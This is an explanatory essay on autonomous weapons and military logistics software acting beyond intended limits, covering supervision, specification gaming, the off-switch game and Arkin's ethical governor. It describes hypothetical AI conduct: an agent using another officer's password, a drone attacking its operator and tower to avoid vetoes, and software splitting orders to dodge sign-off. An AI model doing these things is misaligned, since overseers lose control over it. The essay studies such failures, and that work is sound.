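# Autonomous Military and Logistics Systems Acting Beyond Their Intended Moral Limits Without Human Supervision

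## What counts as acting beyond intended limits

Autonomous military systems are weapons, vehicles and software that carry out tasks in war without a person directing each step. The weapons include sea mines, ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and drones that circle an area until they find a tank. Other systems propose targets to officers, forecast how much fuel a brigade will need, or drive a truck to the front. People disagree about whether such systems do things that their designers and commanders did not intend and would not have allowed, and about how far human supervision prevents this.

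Part of that disagreement is about words. When an armed drone destroys a bus, a better camera would fix the problem if the cause was a camera fault, but not if it was a poor description of the target or an officer's order that the drone carried out exactly.

### Weapons that select their own targets

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. The change from "human" to "operator" matters little because the directive defines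 an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

A weapon "selects" a target by comparing sensor readings of heat, shape, speed or a radar signal with a target profile, a general description of a type of object. A match triggers the strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the American directive does not apply to them. Whether autonomous weapons already have a long record of killing civilians therefore depends partly on which definition one uses.

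The ICRC notes in its shorter position statement that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user intends a class of strikes within some area and period. The ICRC therefore holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that the commander must judge at that moment whether every strike that could follow would be lawful. It concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On any view, time passes between the human judgement and the explosion, and during that time a crew may surrender or an ambulance may park beside the radar.

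Many modern weapons steer themselves without being autonomous in this sense. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. A missile that homes in on a ship its crew has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to look for any ship of that class is autonomous. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made the same distinction in September 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He added that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for.

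A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons. The legal distinction is clear enough, but in practice it depends on how much attention the person gives each proposal.

### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches and can stop the system. When nobody approves or watches, people are out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, offers everyday comparisons: a pistol does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, while cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver takes over.

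*Warfare* gives a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as an example of an out-of-the-loop weapon. The example does not fit the category neatly, since a commander can switch the gun off, and *Warfare* accepts that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree. It helps to classify a weapon by what people are doing rather than by its hardware, because the same gun goes from on the loop to out of the loop when the soldier watching it walks away. *Warfare* also calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous, whereas under the American directive a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous however closely an operator watches it. The directive uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" for an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An off switch that works too late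 does not meet that condition.

According to the ICRC, operators today supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships where there are no civilians. It says these practices are becoming less strict as armed forces widen the range of targets, develop swarms and use AI in targeting.

### What logistics software controls

Supply systems get less attention than weapons, but an army that runs out of fuel or blood also loses people. These systems start by forecasting how much of each item a unit will need, based on past use. If a unit under fire has stopped reporting its use, the software can wrongly estimate that it needs very little.

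The software uses stock rules to turn the forecast into orders. A common rule is to reorder when stock falls to the amount expected to be used during the delivery time, plus a safety margin. If a brigade burns 40 tonnes of fuel a day, resupply takes three days and the margin is 30 tonnes, the software reorders at 150 tonnes. Route-planning software then chooses roads, vehicles and times, trading speed against risk. The safest route for the convoy may run through a village and draw fire onto the people who live there.

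Setting priorities is the hardest part. Suppose a depot holds 60 units of blood and two field hospitals each ask for 50. Somebody has to decide whether urgency, number of patients, distance or the importance of the military unit should count most. In an automated system, that decision is encoded in numerical weights that an engineer may have entered years before. Autonomous delivery by drone or truck adds choices along the way, such as whether to turn back or where to put down a load when the landing site is crowded.

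Supply systems cause harm mostly when things fail to arrive. This harm is slower than a missile strike and harder to trace. The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and all autonomous systems that are not weapons, so its definitions of failure do not formally cover supply systems, though the ideas still apply.

### Specification, intent and law

Whether a system went beyond its limits depends on whose limits are used as the standard. The narrowest standard is the designer's specification. It covers what the builders wrote down or trained into the system, including its objective, which is the quantity or rule the system is built or trained to satisfy. The US Department of Defense relies mainly on this standard when it defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed".

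In military usage, commander's intent is the purpose and desired end state of an operation. It is wider than the orders themselves, and subordinates use it to judge what to do when those orders no longer fit the situation. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge until dusk so that refugees can cross will understand that the bridge no longer matters if the refugees turn towards another one. Software has access to the purpose only so far as someone has translated it into rules, weights or lines on a map.

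Law and morality stand apart from both. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places these duties on anyone who attacks:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: take every feasible step to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an attack.

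Distinction is sometimes a matter of sorting people and objects into fixed categories. A warship, for example, is a military objective by its nature and remains one. But a school becomes an objective only under particular conditions, such as while soldiers fire from its roof, and a fighter gains protection on surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. The ICRC argues that a fixed target profile cannot account for such changes, and that the judgement is hard to reduce to a formula.

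Moral limits may be stricter than legal ones. The law can permit a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier bathing in a river, but many people would still think it wrong. Governments have found the legal standard easier to agree on. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the UN expert group's final text kept humanitarian law but cut its reference to ethical considerations.

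The American directive combines several of these standards in the term "unintended engagement", which means a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This includes civilian damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing instructions on when troops may use force) and the commander's intent. The directive is right to list those three separately, since a strike can satisfy one and breach another. As worded, however, the term does not cover an unlawful strike on exactly the people the commander meant to kill. "Intended limits" therefore needs a broad definition that covers the legal, moral and operational bounds, written or unwritten, that designers and commanders meant a system to respect.

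### Four kinds of departure

A system can act beyond its intended limits through **misperception or malfunction**. For example, a ship's defensive gun could fire on a returning friendly helicopter because salt has clouded its sensor and it mistakes the helicopter for a missile. This category also includes failures caused by enemy action. The ICRC cites hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions between weapon systems as reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

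A system with an **incomplete objective** can cause harm even when every part works, because the objective left something out. For example, supply software built to maximise the share of orders delivered on time favours depots near the port and lets a besieged outpost run out of insulin. If the outpost would still run out with perfect sensors and flawless code, nothing malfunctioned. The American definition of failure blurs the distinction between an incomplete objective and a malfunction, because its list of causes ranges from coding errors and decoys to "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The distinction matters because correcting an incomplete objective requires someone to work out what the commander wanted that it omits, which an engineer doesn't need to do to fix a coding error.

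**Forbidden means.** Sometimes a system achieves the result people wanted in a way they did not want. Suppose an AI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human input) is told to get shells to an artillery battery by dawn, and it uses another officer's password to reassign ambulances as ammunition trucks. The shells arrive, but the agent has gone outside its authorised scope, meaning the systems, actions and means it had permission to use. Researchers use the term specification gaming when a system satisfies its stated objective in a way that the objective's author did not want, and the term can cover both the ambulances and the insulin. The line between the two cases is not always clear, particularly where everybody understood the limit but nobody stated it.

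**Wrongful order.** A drone crew orders its aircraft to strike anyone who leaves a village after dark, and the drone kills a family walking to a well. The drone has stayed within its orders, and in the commander's view nothing went wrong. The case still matters for unsupervised systems because a soldier given the same order might refuse, delay or report it, and the software removes that chance. The ICRC insists that the decision to attack is always a human one and that people remain accountable for it. Critics worry about a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine's choice came between that person's actions and the result. That worry has little force when someone knowingly gave the order, but more when the machine's behaviour was unpredictable.

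| Departure | Designer's specification | Commander's intent | Law or morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception or malfunction | Breached | Usually breached | Depends on the harm and the care taken |
| Incomplete objective | Met | Breached | Depends on what the objective left out |
| Forbidden means | Met, unless it contained the ban | Aim achieved, limit crossed | Depends on the limit |
| Wrongful order | Met | Met | Breached |

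### Four ways supervision goes missing

The clearest case is a system designed to operate without supervision. For example, an army might launch explosive drones without radios into a valley, so nobody can call them back. The army may have left the radios out deliberately, since a drone without a radio link is immune to radio jamming.

A lost link is different because someone had planned to supervise the system. For example, a crew may be watching an armed drone's video feed when jamming cuts it off, and the drone continues with its last instructions. Whether a drone continues, circles or flies home after losing its link depends on a decision its designer made months earlier.

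A system can also act too quickly, or propose too many actions, for a supervisor to check, even when the supervisor's screen works perfectly. An air-defence operator has four seconds to veto each of thirty interceptions. *Warfare* says that with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, people may be able to step in, but their capacity to monitor and react is far below the machine's. In supply systems the problem is more often volume, as when one planner receives nine thousand proposed orders in a shift.

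Supervision is nominal when a person must approve an action but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. For example, an officer might have to approve every target the software proposes, but see only a name and a map reference and know that her commander overturns refusals. Unlike the air-defence gun, this system waits for human approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make supervision nominal even when the procedure is well designed. The phrase "meaningful human control" is largely meant to rule out such arrangements, though governments dispute its details.

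Restoring human supervision helps more against some kinds of departure than others. An operator can save the friendly helicopter if she has information that the gun's sensor lacks, such as a flight schedule. A supervisor may not notice the starving outpost, because the planner's screen shows an excellent rate of on-time deliveries. The supervisor may also be no protection against a wrongful order if he is the person who gave it.

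Outsiders also have trouble telling which situation applies. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. An official statement that a human was in the loop could be true even if the officer saw only a name and a map reference. Records of how long the officer looked, what she could see and how often anyone refused would give a clearer picture of human involvement, but armed forces seldom publish them.

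## Why an optimising system can depart from what its users meant

An optimising system compares the actions available to it and picks the one that scores highest on its objective. The theoretical concern starts from the fact that an objective leaves things out.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

Suppose supply software has to divide 100 pallets between a combat unit and a field hospital. Its objective is readiness, and each pallet counts for 3 points at the combat unit and 1 at the hospital. The human dispatchers who used to do this job always sent the hospital 30 pallets. They did so because they knew the surgeons and would have been ashamed to send less, although no regulation required it.

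The software maximises 3x + y, where x is the number of pallets sent to the combat unit, y is the number sent to the hospital, and x + y is at most 100. The dispatchers' usual split scores 3 × 70 + 30, or 240 points. Sending everything to the combat unit scores 300, so the hospital gets nothing. Each pallet sent to the hospital instead of the combat unit lowers the score by 2 points, and nothing in the objective offsets that loss.

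All the pallets go to one place because the hundredth pallet there scores as much as the first. If engineers raised the hospital's weight to 2.9, it would still get nothing, and at 3.1 the combat unit would get nothing. A better objective would give the most points for the first few pallets at each place, but somebody would have to know the hospital's needs well enough to set those points. A fixed minimum of 30 pallets is easier to add, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

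A departure from what users meant can take a while to appear. Suppose the combat unit has room to store only 70 of 100 pallets. The software sends it 70 and gives the hospital the other 30, just as the dispatchers did, so every trial before deployment looks fine. Then the unit puts up a second storage tent and the hospital's deliveries stop, because the software had been sending the hospital only what the unit had no room to store.

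*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) holds that nobody can specify a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation, and compares the difficulty to the incomplete contracts that economists study. An employment contract does not list everything the employer would object to either, but a sensible employee fills most of the gaps without being told.

The score's contents also depend on what people can count. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI-supported operations often favour things staff can measure objectively over things they understand only through experience or context. Shells and fuel are easy to count. But part of a hospital's value to an army is that soldiers fight differently when they expect someone to treat them, and stock databases don't record that effect.

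This is a loss of control even though the commander can switch the software off whenever she likes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. One condition is that each subsystem's goals fit the higher goals it serves and the goals of neighbouring subsystems. The pallet software achieves its own goal perfectly, but the commander wanted a force that could keep fighting for months, which includes treating its wounded, and she is no longer getting that.

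### Specification gaming

The pallet software merely neglected the hospital. Software with more options can also game its specification by exploiting the way engineers calculate the score.

Suppose the engineers add a rule that the hospital must receive at least 30 pallets a day. If the rule only counts pallets, the highest-scoring plan fills those 30 with whatever the combat unit needs least, perhaps tent pegs. If the engineers then require medical stores, the highest-scoring plan sends bandages that expire tomorrow, because fresh ones score more points at the front. Each correction rules out one bad plan, but another bad plan then scores highest.

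A dispatcher who satisfied a rule while defeating its purpose would be cheating, but software that does the same is only ranking plans by the one measure it has. Its engineers have to foresee every such loophole, whereas the search needs to find only one. A planner restricted to fixed routes and a fixed packing list has few loopholes to find. Giving it more freedom makes it more useful but also puts more loopholes within its reach.

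People respond to badly chosen measures in much the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1975 management article by Steven Kerr on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Unlike an optimising system, though, a human workforce usually includes someone who finds the result absurd and complains.

### Conditions unlike those of training

Instead of writing an objective, an engineer could train the software on ten years of the dispatchers' records. The software would then send the hospital 30 pallets, as the dispatchers did, but it would not have learned why they sent that many. If a battle tripled the number of wounded, the dispatchers would send far more than 30. The records contain no such day, so the software may well keep sending 30.

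In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) calls this weakness brittleness. An autonomous system follows its programming exactly and cannot depart from it when the instructions stop making sense. Scharre expects many such systems to perform better than people under normal conditions, and he compares them to autopilots. But he worries that they can fail badly, and in ways a person would not, when conditions go beyond what their designers planned for.

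In war, an enemy can deliberately distort what an AI system observes through camouflage, deception and electronic warfare, as Ayeza Areej notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026). Most such systems are static: they learn from a fixed body of data before deployment. Others keep learning in the field, which could keep their training up to date. Areej argues that certification then loses its value, because the weapon's behaviour can change after the tests. An enemy who controls what such a weapon observes also gains some influence over what it learns.

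Armies may field a system before they know how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that time pressure and scarcity in smaller wars could push armed forces towards less controllable AI. They call this plausible but highly conditional, because it depends on how much speed or capability an army gives up for safety. Commanders also have reasons to want predictable weapons.

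According to Scharre, effective control requires an operator to be able to predict how the system will behave, including where it will fail, and to correct it when it does. If the operator predicts wrongly, the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how much time passes before the system is corrected. A gun that waits for approval makes one mistake at a time. If a gun instead fires every ten seconds and its supervisor needs two minutes to understand the problem and stop it, the gun can engage twelve wrong targets. Fifty guns running the same software in the same conditions can engage 600.

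In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, and every other weapon of its type has the same fault. He warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons fire on their own side. Fifty human crews are unlikely to misread the same object in the same way at the same moment. Scharre accepts that people also make mistakes and commit atrocities. His argument is about how much harm each failure causes, and is not evidence that autonomous weapons fail more often than human crews.

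### Accidents between working parts

The failures described so far each involve a single system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow examined failures that arise from interactions between parts. He identified two features of dangerous technologies such as nuclear plants. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect and often cannot see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that where both are present, serious accidents will occasionally happen however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device adds more interactions.

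Two simple supply programs can produce an accident of this kind. A unit needs 40 tonnes of fuel a day. One program forecasts tomorrow's need from today's consumption, and another dispatches that amount. Then every convoy starts losing a quarter of its load to bad roads. On the first day 30 tonnes arrive, and the unit burns 30 because that is all it has. The forecast falls to 30, and 22.5 arrive. On the third day about 17 arrive, less than half of what the unit needs, although the dispatch program has filled every order. Annett and Giordano describe the general pattern, in which staff infer results from the same data that guided the decision, and commanders act on the model's apparent consistency instead of on conditions on the ground.

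A planner can break that loop by telephoning the unit, but weapons may leave no time for a call. Scharre applies Perrow's argument to weapons, noting that as they become more complex, the possible interactions within them and with their surroundings become too numerous to test. Testing is even harder when opposing armies keep their software secret from each other. For example, a drone might switch on its radar when it detects jamming, a battery might fire at any radar that comes on near the border, and a launcher might fire back at any battery that shoots. Each rule is a reasonable defence, but together they could turn radio interference into an exchange of missiles that nobody ordered, and no engineer on either side could have tested the combination.

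Kempkey and colleagues also expect interactions among many different AI and human agents to make failures harder to predict, though they class this among the most speculative parts of their analysis. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extended Perrow's idea from weapons to the governance of AI generally. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that human-machine teams would not, on their own, prevent unintended harm.

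Some organisations nevertheless run very dangerous technology with few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes research on such "high reliability" organisations, including the crews of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. The researchers credit a culture of learning from failures and deferring to experts, and a hierarchy in which authority can move up or down as needed. Some scholars have proposed the same model for autonomous weapons.

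Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any long safe period to luck. Scharre's claim that failures in complex systems become inevitable over a long enough time is true of almost anything that can fail, and it gives a commander no failure rate to plan with. *Machine Failing* criticises both schools for analysing software-heavy military systems too narrowly, and points to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and how developers write the software. The pallet objective had this kind of flaw, which discipline among the dispatchers could not have fixed.

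### The off-switch game

If objectives are incomplete and tests cannot cover everything, the obvious safeguard is a person who can stop the machine. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being stopped, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is the standard answer to some commentators' claim that a machine has no such reason unless somebody programs it to protect itself.

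Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this dispute as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows for certain what that is.

In a hypothetical example, a strike is worth +10 if the target is what it appears to be (probability 0.9) and −50 if it is a civilian vehicle (probability 0.1). Not striking is worth 0.

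| Robot's choice | Good strike (0.9) | Bad strike (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike without asking | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect supervisor | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Striking without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, which is 4. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10, which is 9, because a perfect supervisor allows every good strike and stops every bad one. The robot therefore gains 5 by leaving its off switch alone, and it needs no special rule to make it obey. A robot that aims at the human's benefit loses nothing when the human stops it, because the human stops only bad strikes.

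Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Real supervisors make mistakes and take time. Suppose the supervisor wrongly approves a share e of the bad strikes, and the delay costs c. Asking is then worth 9 − 5e − c. Subtract the 4 points for striking alone, and the value of supervision is:

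**5(1 − e) − c**

A supervisor who approves one bad strike in five, and whose delay subtracts 1 point, adds a net 3 points. If she approves four in five with the same delay, she adds nothing, and with any longer delay the army would score better without her. When supervision is nominal and an officer approves everything, e, the share of bad strikes approved, is 1, and the check only subtracts points for the delay. Experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors therefore help determine whether a human check is worth having.

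The formula leaves out good strikes that the supervisor wrongly refuses. If she refuses a share f of them, supervision loses a further 9f. Even with no delay and no bad approvals, refusing five of every nine good strikes would cancel the whole benefit. Armies worry about this error more than their critics do. Which error matters more depends heavily on the −50, which is an invented figure. Someone who scores the death of a family in a car at −500 instead would find supervision worth having even when slow and unreliable.

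Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat human error with a smoother model, in which people are likelier to make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to ask is

**Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)**

Here μ is the average of the robot's estimate and σ² is its variance, a measure of uncertainty. The term E[π′] measures how sharply the human's approval rises as the action becomes more valuable, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has most reason to ask when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the action's real value. The paper's counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

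### Where the game's assumptions fail

The robot in the game works from its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the drone's software puts the chance of a bad strike at 0.001 when the true chance is 0.1. It calculates that a perfect supervisor would add only 0.05 points, so it strikes without asking if the delay would lose 0.1 points. The supervisor would actually have added 4.9 points. Unfamiliar conditions are doubly dangerous because software that misreads a new kind of vehicle may also be too confident in its reading.

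*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a machine that estimates human preferences from signals. If the human is fallible, the machine must retain some uncertainty, or it will disable its off switch. Engineers cannot simply maximise that uncertainty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies lowers the value of the robot's work, and lowers it more steeply when the robot has many options. A drone that asks about everything also tires the person answering, whose error rate, e, is unlikely to stay the same through the night.

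The game also assumes that the human knows whatever the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has to delete files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code is written for. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one and loses 5 points, while code for the old system loses only 1 point on the new one. If all four combinations are equally likely, an assistant that always asks the user before running its code averages 1 point. An assistant that runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, averages 1.75.

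The human in this example is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals, yet the best policy is sometimes for the assistant to act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that the obvious remedy, giving the human more information, can make the assistant ask less often. A drone with an infrared camera and an officer who has heard about a ceasefire are in a similar position, since each has information that the decision requires and the other lacks. A commander might still insist that the drone always ask, and accept a lower average score, because she thinks a person should decide who dies. The game doesn't account for that reason unless someone includes it in the payoffs.

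*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may also be unable to process data fast enough, as in stock trading over milliseconds. Garber and colleagues point to later work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original results hold only if asking for human feedback has no downside, which is rarely true in air defence. The original game also lasts one round and treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources were available, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

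The off-switch game assumes that the machine aims at human benefit and is unsure what that is, and of the game's assumptions this is the furthest from present weapons. Engineers normally give a system a fixed score, which it treats as correct. In the game, such a robot has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a shutdown command that acts as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. The machine should neither block the command nor trigger it, and should otherwise keep working. This is closer to what a commander wants from a halt order, which should work even when the drone's software rates the strike as excellent.

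### The simulated drone that killed its operator

In 2023 a story spread widely that seemed to show a military drone making the off-switch calculation. It came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes his remarks as the Society first published them. In his account, an AI drone was assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final "go/no go". Training had rewarded it for destroying the sites, so it treated refusals as interference and attacked the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

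The Air Force and Hamilton both said that none of this happened, in the air or in a simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). According to the Society's correction, the thought experiment came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not trace its source or independently verify which simulations the Air Force had run. It found no evidence that the incident had occurred as first described.

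The story is coherent as a thought experiment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for destroying each of ten missile sites, and the operator can veto three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator before any veto arrives earns 100. If the trainers then add a penalty of 100 for killing the operator, that plan earns nothing, but destroying the tower still earns 100. This is specification gaming against a patched objective, as with the expired bandages. Withholding points for vetoed sites would not help, because no veto arrives once the tower is gone. The score would have to depend on what the operator would have decided, which is roughly what the robot in the off-switch game tries to estimate.

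The story cannot show how likely this behaviour is. It requires a drone that can target its own side's people and equipment, training in which the drone tries such attacks often enough to learn that they raise its score, and a scoring rule that no competent tester has examined. Hamilton remarked that nobody needed to run the experiment, but an experiment would have settled how likely the behaviour is. Tests in which AI agents actually exceeded their authorised scope are much better evidence. The drone is not an observed case and cannot accurately be cited as one, because the events in the story did not happen.

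### Narrow weapons and open-ended goals

Sceptics reply that real weapons are nothing like Hamilton's drone. A loitering munition compares camera images with a target profile and dives when they match. It has no plan beyond the dive, and its software has no representation of an operator, a tower or a veto, so it could not work out that destroying the tower would prevent the veto. On this view, arguments about machines that resist shutdown apply only to a hypothetical general intelligence, not to the equipment an army owns.

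The reply is largely right about shutdown. The incentive to disable an off switch can only affect behaviour if the system can compare plans and some of those plans affect its supervisor. Neither a munition with a fixed profile nor a ship's gun meets that condition.

The reply is much weaker against the other arguments. The pallet software has no open-ended goal, yet it still leaves the hospital with nothing. The fuel forecast does little more than subtract. A munition that dives on a school bus because the bus resembles a troop carrier has no goal beyond matching its target profile. Scharre's examples of autonomous systems include toasters and thermostats, because his account of failure requires only a gap between what the operator intended and what the system does. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence, even if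 nothing else gains that control.

How narrow a system is also depends on which actions engineers make available to it, and a software update can change those. Suppose an army requires an officer's signature on any order above 50 pallets, and the signature takes six hours. Its planning software scores points for fast delivery, and an update lets it choose the size of each order. When a unit requests 98 pallets, the software issues two orders of 49 to avoid the six-hour wait. No officer sees either order, so the software has avoided supervision without having any representation of an officer.

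## Whether a machine can keep moral limits without a person

When engineers know that an objective is incomplete, they can add prohibitions that the software must obey even when breaking them would raise its score. Roboticists and philosophers have argued since the 2000s about whether such prohibitions could replace a soldier's conscience and, if so, whether armies should rely on them.

A single case can illustrate most of the arguments. A soldier climbs out of a trench at dusk, holding his rifle above his head with both hands. An armed drone overhead has lost its radio link, so nobody can approve or stop a shot. The law of war forbids killing the soldier if he is surrendering, but he is a lawful target if he is about to jump into the next trench and keep fighting.

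### Robots without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He says soldiers often break these laws, largely because they are frightened, angry or under stress, and people in that state tend to fit new information to what they already expect. A robot need not have these weaknesses. Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, but he argues that if engineers can also make them apply the laws of war, they should break those laws less often than soldiers do, and fewer civilians will die.

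He bases the first premise on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was unnecessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

A nervous young soldier in the opposite trench might shoot the man with the rifle for fear of being killed if he waits. An autonomous drone can wait, because the army loses only a machine if it waits too long. A remote pilot can also wait, because he is not on board. But Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, report that remote pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. Arkin's argument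 therefore still has some force against remote control, but less than it has against soldiers in a trench.

### The ethical governor

The argument also needs a machine that can apply the laws of war. Arkin and his colleagues designed a component for this called the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes a shot and the hardware that fires it. As Communications of the ACM describes it, the governor uses a form of logic to determine whether a human has created an obligation to engage the target and whether any prohibition forbids it. The full procedure has four steps:

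1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is an enemy convoy" or "the target is near a hospital". An identification counts only if its certainty passes a threshold chosen before the mission.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If any of them applies, the weapon does not fire.
3. It checks the obligations, which are orders that require force, such as "engage enemy convoys". If none applies, the weapon does not fire.
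4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance, the weapon does not fire.

In short, the governor permits a shot only if

**no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and H ≤ L(n)**

where H is the expected harm to civilians, n is the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5, and L(n) is the most harm allowed at that level. In the prototype, a target of importance 2 allowed only low civilian harm, while a target of importance 5 allowed high harm.

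The designers ran the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might die. The designers had made up the weapon data and the harm limits, so these runs show that the logic works when its inputs are correct, but not that a real drone could supply correct inputs.

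The design does avoid one fault of the pallet software, which would give up a hospital's supplies for a higher score. The governor's prohibitions apply no matter how large the military advantage of breaking one would be.

The governor has a rule for the man climbing out of the trench. If a target has surrendered, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. But the software must first detect the surrender. Suppose the threshold for firing is 90% and the software classifies him as an enemy soldier with 94% certainty. That classification is correct, because a surrendering enemy is still an enemy soldier, but if the sensors miss the surrender, the prohibition does not apply and the drone may shoot him.

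Engineers could reverse the rule and require evidence that a target is not surrendering. Few soldiers provide such evidence before they open fire, so the drone would hardly ever attack infantry. Arkin himself says that "daunting problems" remain, including how to tell combatants from noncombatants, and that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

### Judgements that depend on context

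Sharkey (2009) objected that no autonomous system could sense the difference between combatants and innocent people. That objection weakens as sensors improve, and image recognition has improved a great deal since 2009.

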